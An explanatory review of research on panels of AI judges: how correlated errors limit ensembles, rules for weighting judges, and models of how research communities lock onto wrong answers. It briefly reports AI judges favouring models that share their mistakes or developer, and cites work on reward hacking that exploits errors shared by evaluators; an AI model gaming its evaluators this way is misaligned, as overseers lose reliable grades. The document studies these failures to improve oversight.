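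Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a gap of this kind in practice. Chen gave a set of mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, so no vote among them could have got any of those right. These were 5.2% of the set, while a standard statistical model fitted to the 67 models' pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 17 such problems.

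### Overlap and capability

Two studies from 2025 found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with the 33% expected from guessing randomly among the three wrong options. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

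The comparison with chance assumes that every wrong option is equally tempting, but exam questions are usually designed so that some are more tempting than others. Some of the overlap may therefore come from the questions rather than the models. The source of the overlap makes no difference to a panel, because the votes still go to the same wrong answer.

Models shared more errors when they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for these factors. An AI judge that marks answers by comparing them with its own will mark a mistake as correct if it has made the same one. Kim and colleagues found that such judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the judge's own company.

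Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of items, so high agreement between good models is not surprising in itself. The measure is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

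similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The observed agreement reflects the probability a model gives to each option, as well as its top choice. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same band. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend, and the cause remains unresolved.

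Nine judges then marked the answers of 39 models without a reference solution. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after correcting for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Qwen model 41%. Leaving a model out of the panel that judges it is therefore not enough to prevent favouritism, because a judge from another developer may still make similar mistakes.

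### Two judges that accept the same false claim

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study the smallest possible panel. Two models each decide whether a claim is true, and a false agreement occurs when both accept a claim that is false. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, then

false agreement = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

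The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. With error rates of 10% and 5%, independent judges would both accept 0.5% of false claims. A correlation of 0.3 raises this to about 2.5%. The joint error rate can't exceed the better judge's error rate, here 5%, and it can't fall below p₁ + p₂ − 1 when that number is positive. So if we know only each judge's accuracy, the joint error rate could be anywhere from 0.5% under independence to ten times that in the worst case.

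The researchers tested 15 open-weight models, with between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters, on five datasets. They also tested whether judgments read from a model's internal activations are more independent than its written answers. For this they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict from the activations whether a claim is true. After they matched how often the two methods labeled claims true, pairs of written answers had 13.3% false agreement and pairs of probes had 9.1%. The improvement came mostly from higher accuracy. The independence term fell from 9.3 to 5.4 percentage points, while the correlation term fell only from 4.0 to 3.7.

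Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between probe errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, false agreement was slightly higher across families than within them. This weakens the case for the usual advice to mix vendors, at least as a substitute for measuring overlap directly. These results come from open models reading fixed claims, and the effect could differ for the strongest closed models.

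Some false agreements can be detected without knowing the right answers. Suppose an operator asks two models whether 61 is below 72 and, separately, whether it is above 72. If both models answer yes to both questions, they must have accepted the same false claim, because exactly one of the two claims is true. The rate at which both models contradict themselves in this way is therefore a guaranteed minimum for false agreement. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their written answers were false, and this method could certify 2% to 11%. It misses every case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are then consistent.

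### Shared error and individual error

Why does adding judges stop helping, and why does so much of the error stay hidden? Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, answer both questions by splitting each judge's error in two. In the simplest version of their model, a judge's score for a response is

score = true quality + shared error + individual error

The shared error is the same for every judge on that response. The individual errors are independent of it and of one another, and they average zero over many responses. When k judges' scores are averaged, the shared error passes into the average unchanged, while the individual errors partly cancel. The variance of the average's error is therefore

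variance of shared error + (variance of individual error) / k

The ceiling on effective votes follows from this. If each judge's error has a variance of 1, the correlation between two judges' errors equals the variance of the shared part. Kohli's MNLI figure therefore makes the shared part 0.391 and the individual part 0.609. Averaging nine judges reduces the individual part to 0.068, for a total variance of 0.459, which is equivalent to 1 / 0.459, or 2.18, effective votes. Adding more judges can't reduce the shared part, so the ceiling is 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

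A panel's disagreement reflects only the judges' individual errors, not the error they share. To measure it, we subtract the panel's average from each judge's score. True quality and shared error are in both, so they cancel, leaving only differences between individual errors. With k judges, the expected disagreement is (k − 1) / k times the variance of the individual error. The average can therefore be badly wrong even when the judges agree closely, or nearly right when they disagree widely.

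Suppose three judges score an essay 9, 8 and 7. The essay may deserve an 8, with individual errors of +1, 0 and −1. Or it may deserve a 6, with the same individual errors and a shared error of +2, perhaps because all three judges favor long essays. Both cases produce the same scores, so no calculation on those scores can tell them apart.

Afrin and Shihab prove that this holds in general. For any pattern of scores over a set of responses, we can add some amount to the true quality of each response and subtract the same amount from every judge's error on it, with the amounts averaging zero over the set. This changes the shared error but leaves every score the same, along with every statistic computed from the scores, including the mean, the spread and the correlations between judges. Detecting shared error therefore takes either an outside check or a further assumption about the truth. The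 contradiction test of Gorbett and colleagues does the latter, using the fact that exactly one of two claims is true. Kohli could measure overlap because people had labelled the items.

A stronger AI judge is an imperfect outside check. If an operator treats its score as the truth, its mistakes look like errors shared by the whole panel. Li and colleagues saw the same effect with human labels: when they used five labels per item as the reference instead of 100, the panel's errors looked less varied, although the AI verdicts hadn't changed. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside checks can correct for this if their errors are independent of each other and of the panel's. They suggest combining different kinds of check, such as an exact test and a separate judge, rather than two closely related models. They also analyse systems that search many responses for the one with the highest score,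 which makes shared errors more harmful.

In a real panel, Claude and Gemini may share an error that Llama does not make, so the panel disagrees but the majority is wrong. A judge that scores every response harshly also creates disagreement, but this is not evidence about any particular response. An operator can remove a constant difference by using a separate set of items to calibrate each judge's scores, though a judge that is harsh only on certain topics will still cause some disagreement.

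### Split and unanimous verdicts

A split vote is still a useful warning. On Kohli's 1,000 MNLI items, the panel was unanimous on 319 and right on 90.9% of them. On the other 681, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. A perfect reviewer who checked every split vote would have caught about 251 of the panel's 280 errors, or 90%, by reviewing 68% of the items. That is better than checking items at random, but still a lot of work. Disagreement reveals less in the smallest panels. In experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, a second probe disagreed on only about 40% of the false claims that the more accurate probe had accepted.

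Unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks. If both answers to a yes-or-no question start out equally likely, a judge that is right 80% of the time gives odds of 4 to 1 in favor of its verdict. Three independent judges that agree would give odds of 64 to 1, but three copies of one judge would still give only 4 to 1. Kohli's simulation of independent judges implied that unanimous verdicts would be wrong about 0.02% of the time, but they were actually wrong 9.1% of the time.

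Asking one model repeatedly is even riskier. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed runs in which GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. For 77% of the questions, at least 80% of its answers were the same, and almost half of those common answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini's answers were less consistent but about as accurate. Agreement is even weaker evidence when judges have conferred, because they may have copied one another.

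A reviewer who saw only split votes would never see the 29 MNLI items on which Kohli's judges unanimously chose the wrong label. The operator could not count such items from the votes alone, but could estimate their number by checking a random sample of the unanimous verdicts against an outside source. In a sample of 100, about nine would have been wrong.

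## Can a better combining rule replace kept disagreement?

Checking a sample of verdicts against an outside source also shows how often each judge is right, so an operator can give the more accurate judges more weight. If the weights are good enough, each dissent already affects the result according to how accurate the judge is, and there might be no reason to consider dissent separately.

### Weighting judges by their track record

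Suppose several judges answer yes-or-no questions and make their errors independently. If a judge is right with probability p, the best weight for its vote is

weight = log(p / (1 − p))

A judge that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 70% of the time has a weight of 0.85. The side with the larger total weight wins, so one 90% judge outweighs two 70% judges (2.20 to 1.69) but not three (2.54).

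The rule follows from Bayes' theorem. Adding logarithms, as the rule does, is the same as multiplying odds. If both answers start out equally likely, a "yes" from the 90% judge makes the odds 9 to 1 in favour of yes, and each "no" from a 70% judge divides those odds by 7/3. After two "no" verdicts, the odds are about 1.65 to 1, so yes is still 62% likely.

A judge that is right half the time has a weight of 0. A judge that is right 30% of the time has a weight of −0.85, so its "yes" counts as a vote for "no". Reversed, its verdicts are right 70% of the time, which makes it as useful as a 70% judge. The operator has to know the judge's record to do this. In an ordinary majority vote, where its verdicts aren't reversed, the same judge makes the panel less accurate. Reversal also depends on there being only two possible answers. With three labels, knowing that a verdict is wrong still leaves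 two possibilities.

Weights based on a few items can be far off. A judge that got all three of its test items right would have an infinite weight. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) avoids this by adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each judge's record, which gives this judge a weight of log(4/1), or 1.39.

Correlated errors are harder to deal with. Suppose one judge is right 80% of the time, and two others are right 70% of the time but are copies of each other. A rule that weights each judge by the log-odds of its accuracy lets the copies outvote the first judge by 1.69 to 1.39. Together the copies carry only one judge's evidence, worth 0.85, so the rule picks the less likely answer even though it uses the correct accuracy for each judge. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan,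 2026) constructs a three-judge case in which this kind of rule picks the wrong label with near-certainty.

They also describe an artificial case in which each judge on a large panel votes yes half the time, whatever the truth is, so every weight is 0. When the truth is yes, most of the judges vote the same way, whether that is yes or no, and when it is no, they split about evenly. The amount of disagreement is therefore almost enough to determine the answer, but a weighted total would miss this evidence completely because no single vote carries any information.

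### Estimating reliability without known answers

Measuring a judge's track record requires items with known answers. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating judges' reliability without them. In its usual form, the method starts with a provisional answer to each item, such as the majority verdict. It compares each judge's verdicts with these answers to estimate how often the judge confuses one label with another. It then uses those estimates to recalculate how likely each answer is, giving more weight to judges that look reliable. It repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing.

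Dawid–Skene also assumes that judges make errors independently, and it has no outside source to correct it when they don't. If five of nine judges share a bias, their agreement sets the provisional answers. The method then rates those five as accurate and gives less weight to the four that disagreed. Further rounds can make this worse.

Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, estimate judges' reliability from comparisons, in which a judge gives the probability that one text is better than another. They start from the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each text a hidden score and converts the difference between two scores into the probability of preferring the first text. Their version, BT-sigma, first divides the difference by sigma, a number specific to each judge. If two texts are 2 points apart, a judge with a sigma of 1 should prefer the better one with probability 0.88,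 and a judge with a sigma of 4 with probability 0.62. The method finds the scores and sigmas that together best fit all the comparisons. A judge whose choices don't fit a consistent ranking, such as one that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, ends up with a large sigma and little influence.

They tested this with eight small open-weight judges on summaries of 100 news articles. When they averaged the judges' probabilities, the resulting ranking correlated with human scores at 0.452. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model raised this to 0.494, and BT-sigma to 0.505. Most of the improvement therefore came from fitting a consistent ranking, and little came from weighting the judges differently. The best single judge reached 0.504. Weights may matter more on smaller panels. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026), which used 18 judges to rank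 45 models, found that weights helped most when judges or comparisons were scarce.

BT-sigma's estimates tracked the judges' real performance, with a correlation of 0.72. But the method rewards consistency, so it would also reward a judge that always prefers the longer text. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that distinguishing "a consistent biased majority from a correct minority" is impossible without ground truth.

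### Calibrating the whole panel

Li argues that an operator who does have known answers should keep all the judges, rather than follow the usual advice to keep the most accurate and drop the rest. A rule that combines six verdicts can give the sixth no weight and match the best five-judge rule, so the best six-judge rule cannot have a higher expected loss. Li proves this for the Brier and logarithmic losses. The best achievable loss falls if the new verdict carries information about the truth that the others lack, and otherwise stays the same.

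The proof holds even if the judges are bad or their errors are correlated. A duplicate judge can make a plain average worse, but the ideal rule would ignore the duplicate.

Nobody has the ideal rule, though, because a panel of 38 yes-or-no judges can produce about 275 billion patterns of votes, and a few hundred labelled items are too few to learn what each pattern implies about the right answer. Li instead gives each judge a log-odds weight, as if the judges were independent, and then corrects the pooled probability in stages. The first stretches and shifts the log-odds of that probability to match the labelled items. The second, beta calibration, fits a three-parameter curve that can treat high and low probabilities differently. An optional last stage returns a set of answers that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time.

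Li tested this on four benchmarks in which judges pick the better of two responses. Many of the judges were reward models, which are trained to score outputs. For each of 100 random splits, Li fit the weights and curves on half of the items and measured the logarithmic loss on the other half.

| Benchmark | Items | Judges | Loss of the full panel | Loss of the top five judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
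| JudgeBench | 350 | 38 | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 104 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 | 174 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| LLMBar | 419 | 53 | 0.012 | 0.014 |

Before calibration, the top five judges did better than the full panel. On JudgeBench, they had a loss of 0.59 and were right 79% of the time, while the full panel had a loss of 1.22 and was right 74% of the time. Li attributes the full panel's high loss to overconfidence, which one would expect from adding up the weights of 38 correlated judges.

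The losses after calibration are hard to believe. On JudgeBench, the same calibration raised the accuracy of a simple majority vote from 70.4% to 100%. A calibration curve converts each share of votes into a probability. It can change the share needed to pass, but it cannot separate right from wrong among items with the same share. The most likely explanation is that nearly every item in the data had the same right answer, which a flexible curve could fit almost regardless of how the judges voted. This doesn't affect the proof, but someone would need to repeat the experiment with balanced answers before an operator could rely on the measured advantage.

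The same doubt applies to the estimates of how many labels the method needs. Li reports that beta calibration began to work at about 30 labelled items. On RewardBench, the full panel reached a loss of 0.01 with 75 labels, while the top five needed more than 300. The labelled items must also cover the full range of difficulty, because curves fitted to easy items corrected hard ones poorly.

Keeping every judge didn't always help, even in these results. On LLMBar, the ten most accurate judges did at least as well as all 53, which included two that were right only 41% and 45% of the time. Reversing those two judges' verdicts gains little, because both are close to chance. On RewardBench 2, adding four judges with some missing verdicts to the 174 reward models slightly raised the loss, although the same four helped when the weights came from Dawid–Skene. Li recommends removing judges whose verdicts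 are often unreadable or that are reliably worse than chance. Removing the reliably worse-than-chance judges seems inconsistent with the theory, in which a reliably wrong judge is useful.

### Better probabilities, same verdicts

Kohli tested whether better weights could make up for correlated errors, measuring only the accuracy of the panel's final label. Compared with a majority vote, Dawid–Skene lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points on MNLI, made almost no difference on SNLI and RewardBench, and raised it by 0.8 points on AlphaNLI. The AlphaNLI gain closed 11% of the gap between the majority vote and the simulated independent panel, and no other stable method closed more on any dataset. A method based on the correlations between the judges' errors closed about 21% of the gap on RewardBench, but did worse than a majority vote on AlphaNLI.

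Weighting the judges by their accuracy on labelled items changed the results by at most 0.2 points. On MNLI, the nine judges ranged from 64% to 72% in accuracy. With weights that similar, the five least accurate judges together outweigh the four most accurate, by about 3.3 to 2.8, so the weighted vote could differ from the majority only by breaking ties.

Kohli's and Li's findings can both hold because they measure different things. Li scores probabilities after calibrating them on labels and compares the full panel with a smaller one, while Kohli scores verdicts and compares the panel with a hypothetical one whose members err independently.

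Calibration can greatly reduce a panel's logarithmic loss without changing its accuracy. In Kohli's MNLI data, 9.1% of the unanimous verdicts were wrong. A rule that treated the judges as independent would be about 99.98% confident in the unanimous verdicts, for an average logarithmic loss of about 0.78. Calibration would lower the confidence to about 91% and the loss to about 0.30. The accuracy would stay the same because no verdict would change.

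The lower figure helps an operator who uses the panel's confidence to decide what to check. But it doesn't show which unanimous verdicts are wrong, because a combining rule's only input in those cases is the label the judges agreed on.

### Looking for the error that judges share

Some newer rules are designed to distinguish agreement due to quality from agreement due to a shared bias. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) models each score as depending on the response's quality and on confounders, which are hidden influences on several judges at once, such as a preference for long answers. It also allows for direct links between particular judges. CARE extracts the hidden factors from the correlations between scores, without labels. It then usually treats the strongest shared factor as quality and weights the judges by how closely their scores follow it.

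This works if quality is the strongest factor in the panel's scores. If length had a stronger effect, CARE would treat length as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated items as a safeguard.

Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, prove for a simple model that scores alone, however many there are, cannot show which shared factor is quality, much as Afrin and Shihab found for shared error. Shin and Sala therefore change a response's length or formatting while trying to keep its quality the same, and have the same judges score it again. If the quality is unchanged, any change in the scores comes from the bias or from noise. The method then reduces the influence of the patterns that changed most.

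VoirDire had the best result on 11 of 12 datasets. On Yelp reviews, the average error was 1.09 for the plain mean, 0.69 for CARE and 0.51 for VoirDire. On Chatbot Arena, where the task is to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, the plain mean was right 55% of the time, the better version of CARE 60% and VoirDire 65%. All the judges were small models, with at most 14 billion parameters, so stronger judges might gain less. Shin and Sala also used labelled items to choose the alterations and settings. VoirDire can only find biases that somebody thought to test for.

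Kohli predicted, but did not test, that CARE would run into the same limit as other ways of weighting correlated votes. VoirDire is less exposed to that limit because it collects new evidence, the scores for altered responses, which no combining rule could recover from the original verdicts.

### The cost of ignoring outliers

Other rules don't use track records and instead limit the effect of any judge that goes badly wrong on a particular item. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) shows that a single corrupted judge can shift a panel's mean without limit, however many other judges there are. This can happen only if scores can fall outside the scale. If software enforces a scale from 0 to 4, one judge out of three can move the mean by at most 1.33 points.

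Corrupted scores occur in practice. When software can't read a judge's output, it may record a zero, and this happened to the smallest judge on 33% of the items in one dataset.

RoPoLL replaces the mean with the geometric median. If each judge scores several attributes, such as accuracy and clarity, those scores define a point. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' points. With one score per judge, it is the ordinary median. A separate median for each attribute can miss some faults. Suppose a response deserves 2.5 out of 5 on both attributes, and a faulty judge gives it 0 and 5. Each score is possible on its own, but the pair is far from where the other judges' points should be.

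Acharya and colleagues corrupted some of the scores of three-judge panels, then compared the errors of the mean and the geometric median against reference ratings. On HelpSteer 2, a dataset with a scale from 0 to 4, they replaced 30% of one panel's scores with random extremes. The typical error was about 1.45 points for the mean and 1.18 for the geometric median. A single judge with 675 billion parameters had an error of 1.55 under the same corruption. When 40% of another panel's scores were wild values, the error was 4,951 for the mean and 9.2 for the geometric median, though a simple range check would have caught most of the wild values. On clean scores, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4% higher than the mean's. The geometric median fails once two of the three judges are corrupted.

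The 6.4% figure doesn't include a more serious drawback. The researchers planted the outliers in these experiments, so an outlier was usually wrong. On a panel whose judges share errors, the outlier may be the only judge that avoided them.

Suppose three judges rate a medical answer from 0 to 10, it passes at 6, and the scores are 8, 7 and 0. The mean is 5 and the median is 7. In one case, the answer deserves an 8, but the software couldn't read the third judge's output and recorded a zero. The median removes the bad score and correctly passes the answer, while the mean fails it. In another case, the answer recommends ten times the safe dose, and only the third judge noticed. The median removes the one correct score and passes a dangerous answer. The mean fails it, although a 5 understates how bad it is. The scores are the same in both cases, so neither rule can get both right.

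A track record can help here if it is detailed enough. Suppose the first two judges are right 80% of the time and the third 60%. Their weights are 1.39, 1.39 and 0.41, so the third judge is outvoted whenever the other two agree against it. But if it is right 95% of the time about doses, its weight on those questions should be 2.94, which exceeds the others' combined 2.77. *JudgeMoE* (2026) varies its weights from item to item in this way. To learn such weights, an operator needs labelled examples of the relevant errors, and these are hardest to find for the rarest errors.

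The operator also needs the individual verdicts. *JudgeMoE* uses each judge's stored scores, so an operator can try several combining rules without running the judges again. An operator who kept only the mean of 5 could not find out that the third judge's zeros on dosing questions were usually right.

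## Why can early consensus fix a community on a wrong answer?

An operator who discards individual verdicts loses evidence the panel already had. A group can also fail to gather new evidence if its members agree too early on what is worth investigating. Economists and philosophers of science have studied this second problem mostly by simulating communities of researchers.

### Testing only what looks best

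The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal published the usual model in 1998. Zollman applied it to science in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007).

In Zollman's version, researchers choose between two treatments for a disease. They know how often the old one works, but not whether the new one is slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, every researcher uses the treatment they think is better, counts the successes and reports them to certain colleagues. Everyone then updates their belief about the new treatment by Bayes' theorem, using their own results and those reported to them.

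Results from the old treatment provide no information about the new one. Once every researcher prefers the old treatment, they get no evidence that could change their minds, even if the new treatment is better. This is called lock-in, and it can happen even when researchers report every result truthfully and interpret it correctly.

Suppose the old treatment works half the time and the new one works 55% of the time, but nobody knows the new one's success rate. Three researchers each start with a Beta(2,2) belief about the new treatment. A Beta(a, b) belief works like a tally of a successes and b failures. Its estimate of the success rate is a / (a + b), and each new result adds one to a or b. All three therefore start with an estimate of 0.5, which ties with the old treatment, and we assume they try the new treatment when there is a tie. Each gives it to ten patients, and they see 3, 4 and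 6 successes.

If they share their results, everyone sees 13 successes in 30 trials. That brings each tally to 15 successes and 19 failures, for an estimated success rate of 15/34, or 0.44. All three go back to the old treatment and stop testing.

If they work apart, their estimates are 5/14, 6/14 and 8/14, or 0.36, 0.43 and 0.57. The first two stop, but the third continues, and with more patients that estimate will probably get close to the true 0.55.

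When the true rate is 55%, three researchers who share their first 30 results, ten each, will all give up after one round about 23% of the time through bad luck. If they work apart, they all give up only when each sees four successes or fewer, which happens about 2% of the time. But if only two give up, the third can't correct them without eventually talking to them.

In Zollman's example, four researchers initially put the chance that a new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, so only the last two test it. Both get mildly discouraging results. Once all four have seen both results, even the most optimistic researcher puts the chance at 0.46, so nobody tests the treatment again. This happens 16% of the time even if the treatment is better. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only their own result, they would have put the chance at about 0.56 and run another test.

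### Who hears whom

Bala and Goyal showed that the pattern of communication can decide whether a community learns the truth. They imagined an infinite line of people, each of whom sees only the results of the neighbours on either side. Under mild assumptions about their starting beliefs, such a community always ends up with the better option. Bala and Goyal then added a "royal family", a small group whose results everyone can see. With this change the community can fail, because one run of bad results in the royal family can discourage everybody from trying the better option at the same time.

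Zollman tested whether this also happens in small groups. In the simulations, the new treatment worked 50.1% of the time and the old one 50%. In a ring, each researcher heard from two neighbours. In a wheel, one researcher in the middle also exchanged results with everyone. In a complete network, everyone heard from everyone. Across 10,000 runs at each group size, the ring settled on the better treatment most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. In reruns of the model with ten researchers, the ring succeeded 97% of the time and the complete network 89%.

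Giving everyone the same access made things worse, so the royal family's special position was not the main problem. Zollman then simulated every possible network of up to six people. Networks with a smaller share of the possible connections learned more reliably, and this share predicted reliability better than any other common measure. After a disappointing round, about four times as many researchers changed treatments in a complete network as in the most reliable sparse one. When only one researcher was still testing the new treatment, the complete network was almost three times as likely as the sparse one to have no one testing it in the next round.

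Sparse networks are more reliable because misleading results spread slowly through them, but accurate results spread slowly too, so the community takes longer to settle on an answer. Zollman concluded that a community has to trade speed against reliability, and that the right balance depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be.

In this model, a community can settle permanently on the wrong answer only by rejecting the new, untested treatment when it is in fact better. If the old treatment is better, researchers in every network eventually learn this, because those who wrongly favour the new one keep using it and so keep producing evidence against it.

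### Stubbornness and transient diversity

Zollman's 2010 follow-up starts with the history of stomach ulcer research. In the early twentieth century, doctors had two explanations for ulcers, excess acid and bacteria. In 1954 a prominent gastroenterologist, Palmer, looked for bacteria in biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found none. Palmer's stain was poor at showing the bacterium responsible, but most researchers dropped the bacterial explanation for more than twenty years, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in work that won them a Nobel Prize in 2005. Zollman argues that no individual scientist behaved badly, and that the field went wrong because too many researchers read Palmer's careful and convincing study.

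In the 2010 model, both treatments are uncertain, and the ring again beats the complete network. Stubbornness provides a second protection. Suppose one researcher starts with a Beta(3,2) belief and another with Beta(60,40), so both expect the new treatment to work 60% of the time. After they see the 13 successes in 30 trials from the example above, the first researcher's estimate drops to 16/35, or 0.46, and that researcher gives up on the treatment. The second researcher's estimate drops only to 73/130, or 0.56, and that researcher keeps testing.

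Zollman varied how strong researchers' starting beliefs could be in groups of seven. When the beliefs were weak, the ring did best. When they were very strong, the complete network did best, because researchers didn't give up too early and plentiful evidence could eventually persuade them. Researchers with very strong beliefs did badly in a ring because they had so little evidence and changed their minds so slowly that many groups still disagreed after 10,000 rounds.

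Either protection can therefore work alone, but using both can prevent a community from ever reaching an answer. Zollman called the goal transient diversity, meaning disagreement that lasts long enough for people to test the alternatives and then ends.

### How often the effect matters

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) is the most important criticism. It reran Zollman's simulations with a much wider range of settings and found that sparse networks helped only when the problem was hard. With six researchers who each ran 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage was about two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and almost nothing at 53% or above. The advantage also shrank in large groups and when researchers collected more data per round. With 100 researchers and a new treatment that worked 50.1% of the time,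 the complete network was right 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average, while the ring was always right but took 1,977 rounds.

In Rosenstock and colleagues' simulations of Zollman's model, the complete network never beat the ring on accuracy. Dense networks do better in other models, where some members try to mislead the rest or researchers often try the option that looks worse. To choose a network, a community would have to know which of these situations it was in, and it usually can't. In particular, it can't know in advance how much better the new treatment is, because that is what it is trying to learn. Rosenstock and colleagues therefore advise against cutting communication, but they accept Zollman's broader point about transient diversity, which holds across the models they examined.

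This is a strong objection to recommending sparse networks in general, but it applies less to small groups. In reruns of the model, the gap between sparse and dense networks grew until the group had about ten members, then shrank to about one percentage point at 100. Panels of AI judges are usually small, and the nine judges in Kohli's study had only about two effective votes. Whether such a panel faces a hard problem depends on its evidence. If one test can show that a code change fails, a few unlucky results are unlikely to mislead anyone.

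Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2024), in *Group problem solving*, extended the simulations to groups of up to 96 researchers, with success rates of 50% and 49% and one trial per researcher per round. After 2,000 rounds, groups of up to eight did best with few connections. Groups of 12 or more did best with about 35% of possible connections, because the right answer hadn't yet reached everyone in the sparsest large groups. With 10,000 rounds, the best share fell to around 20%.

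Networks with similar average accuracy can also differ in risk. In groups of 48, a very sparse network and a dense one both averaged about 80% of members on the better option after 2,000 rounds. In a typical run of the sparse network, roughly 80% of members were right. In the dense network, everyone was right in about three-quarters of runs and everyone was wrong in the rest. The second pattern is worse because an outsider can't tell from a group's unanimity whether it is right.

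### Experiments on search

Experiments with people have often used a different search task, in which a group explores a map to find its highest point. Each player picks a location, learns its height and sees what some of the others have found. Any sensible player can climb to the top of a smooth map with a single peak, but on a rugged map, players may gather on a minor peak and miss a higher one.

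*Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review of research on group problem solving, reports that well-connected groups do best on smooth maps because good locations spread quickly, while less connected groups do better as the map becomes more rugged. This fits the models but not a 2012 experiment by Mason and Watts, in which groups of 16 people searched for 15 rounds and each person saw the choices of three neighbours. An earlier simulation had predicted that networks with long chains between players would do better on complex maps, but groups with short chains scored higher. Mason and Watts thought this was because people copied one another only partly and imprecisely, which kept the search varied even when information spread quickly.

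Scholars disagree about how to interpret this experiment. The account above follows *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026), which used the experiment's data. Zollman's 2025 survey, *Beliefs and Social Networks*, lists it among the experiments in which limiting information helped, while Jonard and colleagues call its findings inconclusive. The wider literature is also divided, and *Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) describes earlier conclusions about networks as contradictory.

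He and colleagues repeated the experiment with 16 copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Without further instructions, the copies tended to start from the centre of the map, so their first locations varied little. Adding one sentence that told each copy to pick its first location at random improved the group's score by more than three times the gap between the best and worst networks. Shorter chains between the copies helped significantly only after this change. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) also found that connectivity did not explain the outcomes in populations of AI agents, although populations of four of the eight tested models confidently adopted false claims. For groups of AI models, variety at the start may matter more than how the models are connected.

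### Wrong answers without a search

Groups can also agree on a wrong answer when they have nothing left to test. One way is through an information cascade, in which people act in turn and each sees what earlier people chose but not why. In an example from Zollman's survey, a bag of marbles is equally likely to be two-thirds red or two-thirds blue. Each person privately draws three marbles, puts them back and announces which colour they think is more common.

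The first person draws two red and one blue and says "red". The second draws two blue and one red, which alone favours blue by 2 to 1. But the first person had no one to follow, so their "red" means that most of their marbles were red, which is 20/7 times as likely with a red bag as with a blue one. Together, the two pieces of evidence favour red by 10 to 7, so the second person also says "red". The third, fourth and fifth people also draw two blue and one red, and they say "red" for the same reason.

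By now the five have drawn nine blue marbles and six red ones, which favours a blue bag by 8 to 1. Nobody knows this, because everyone has heard only "red" five times. To the sixth person, those announcements favour red by about 10 to 1. Even three blue marbles, which favour blue by 8 to 1, wouldn't outweigh them. From this point everyone says "red" whatever they draw, so later people learn nothing from their announcements.

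As in Zollman's model, everybody reasons correctly and the group still ends up wrong. But sharing more evidence, which caused the mistake in the treatment example, would have prevented this cascade. If the five people had shown their marbles instead of announcing a colour, the group would have got the right answer.

In experiments, groups also fail to use all the information their members hold. Some people help the group more than the theory predicts, because they base their guesses on their own marbles and so reveal what they drew. In a related experiment, *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks* (Agranov, Gillen and Persitz, 2025) found that people reacted too little to new information, even when they could see everybody's guesses.

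In another model, usually named after the statistician Morris DeGroot though several people invented it independently, everyone repeatedly replaces their opinion with the average of their own and those they hear. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cath put a probability at 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3. Ben hears both of the others, while Ann and Cath hear only Ben. After one round they are at 0.75, 0.6 and 0.6, and after many rounds they all settle at about 0.64. The plain average of their first opinions is 0.6. The result is higher because Ben's 0.9 counted one and a half times as much as either of the others, only because more people heard it.

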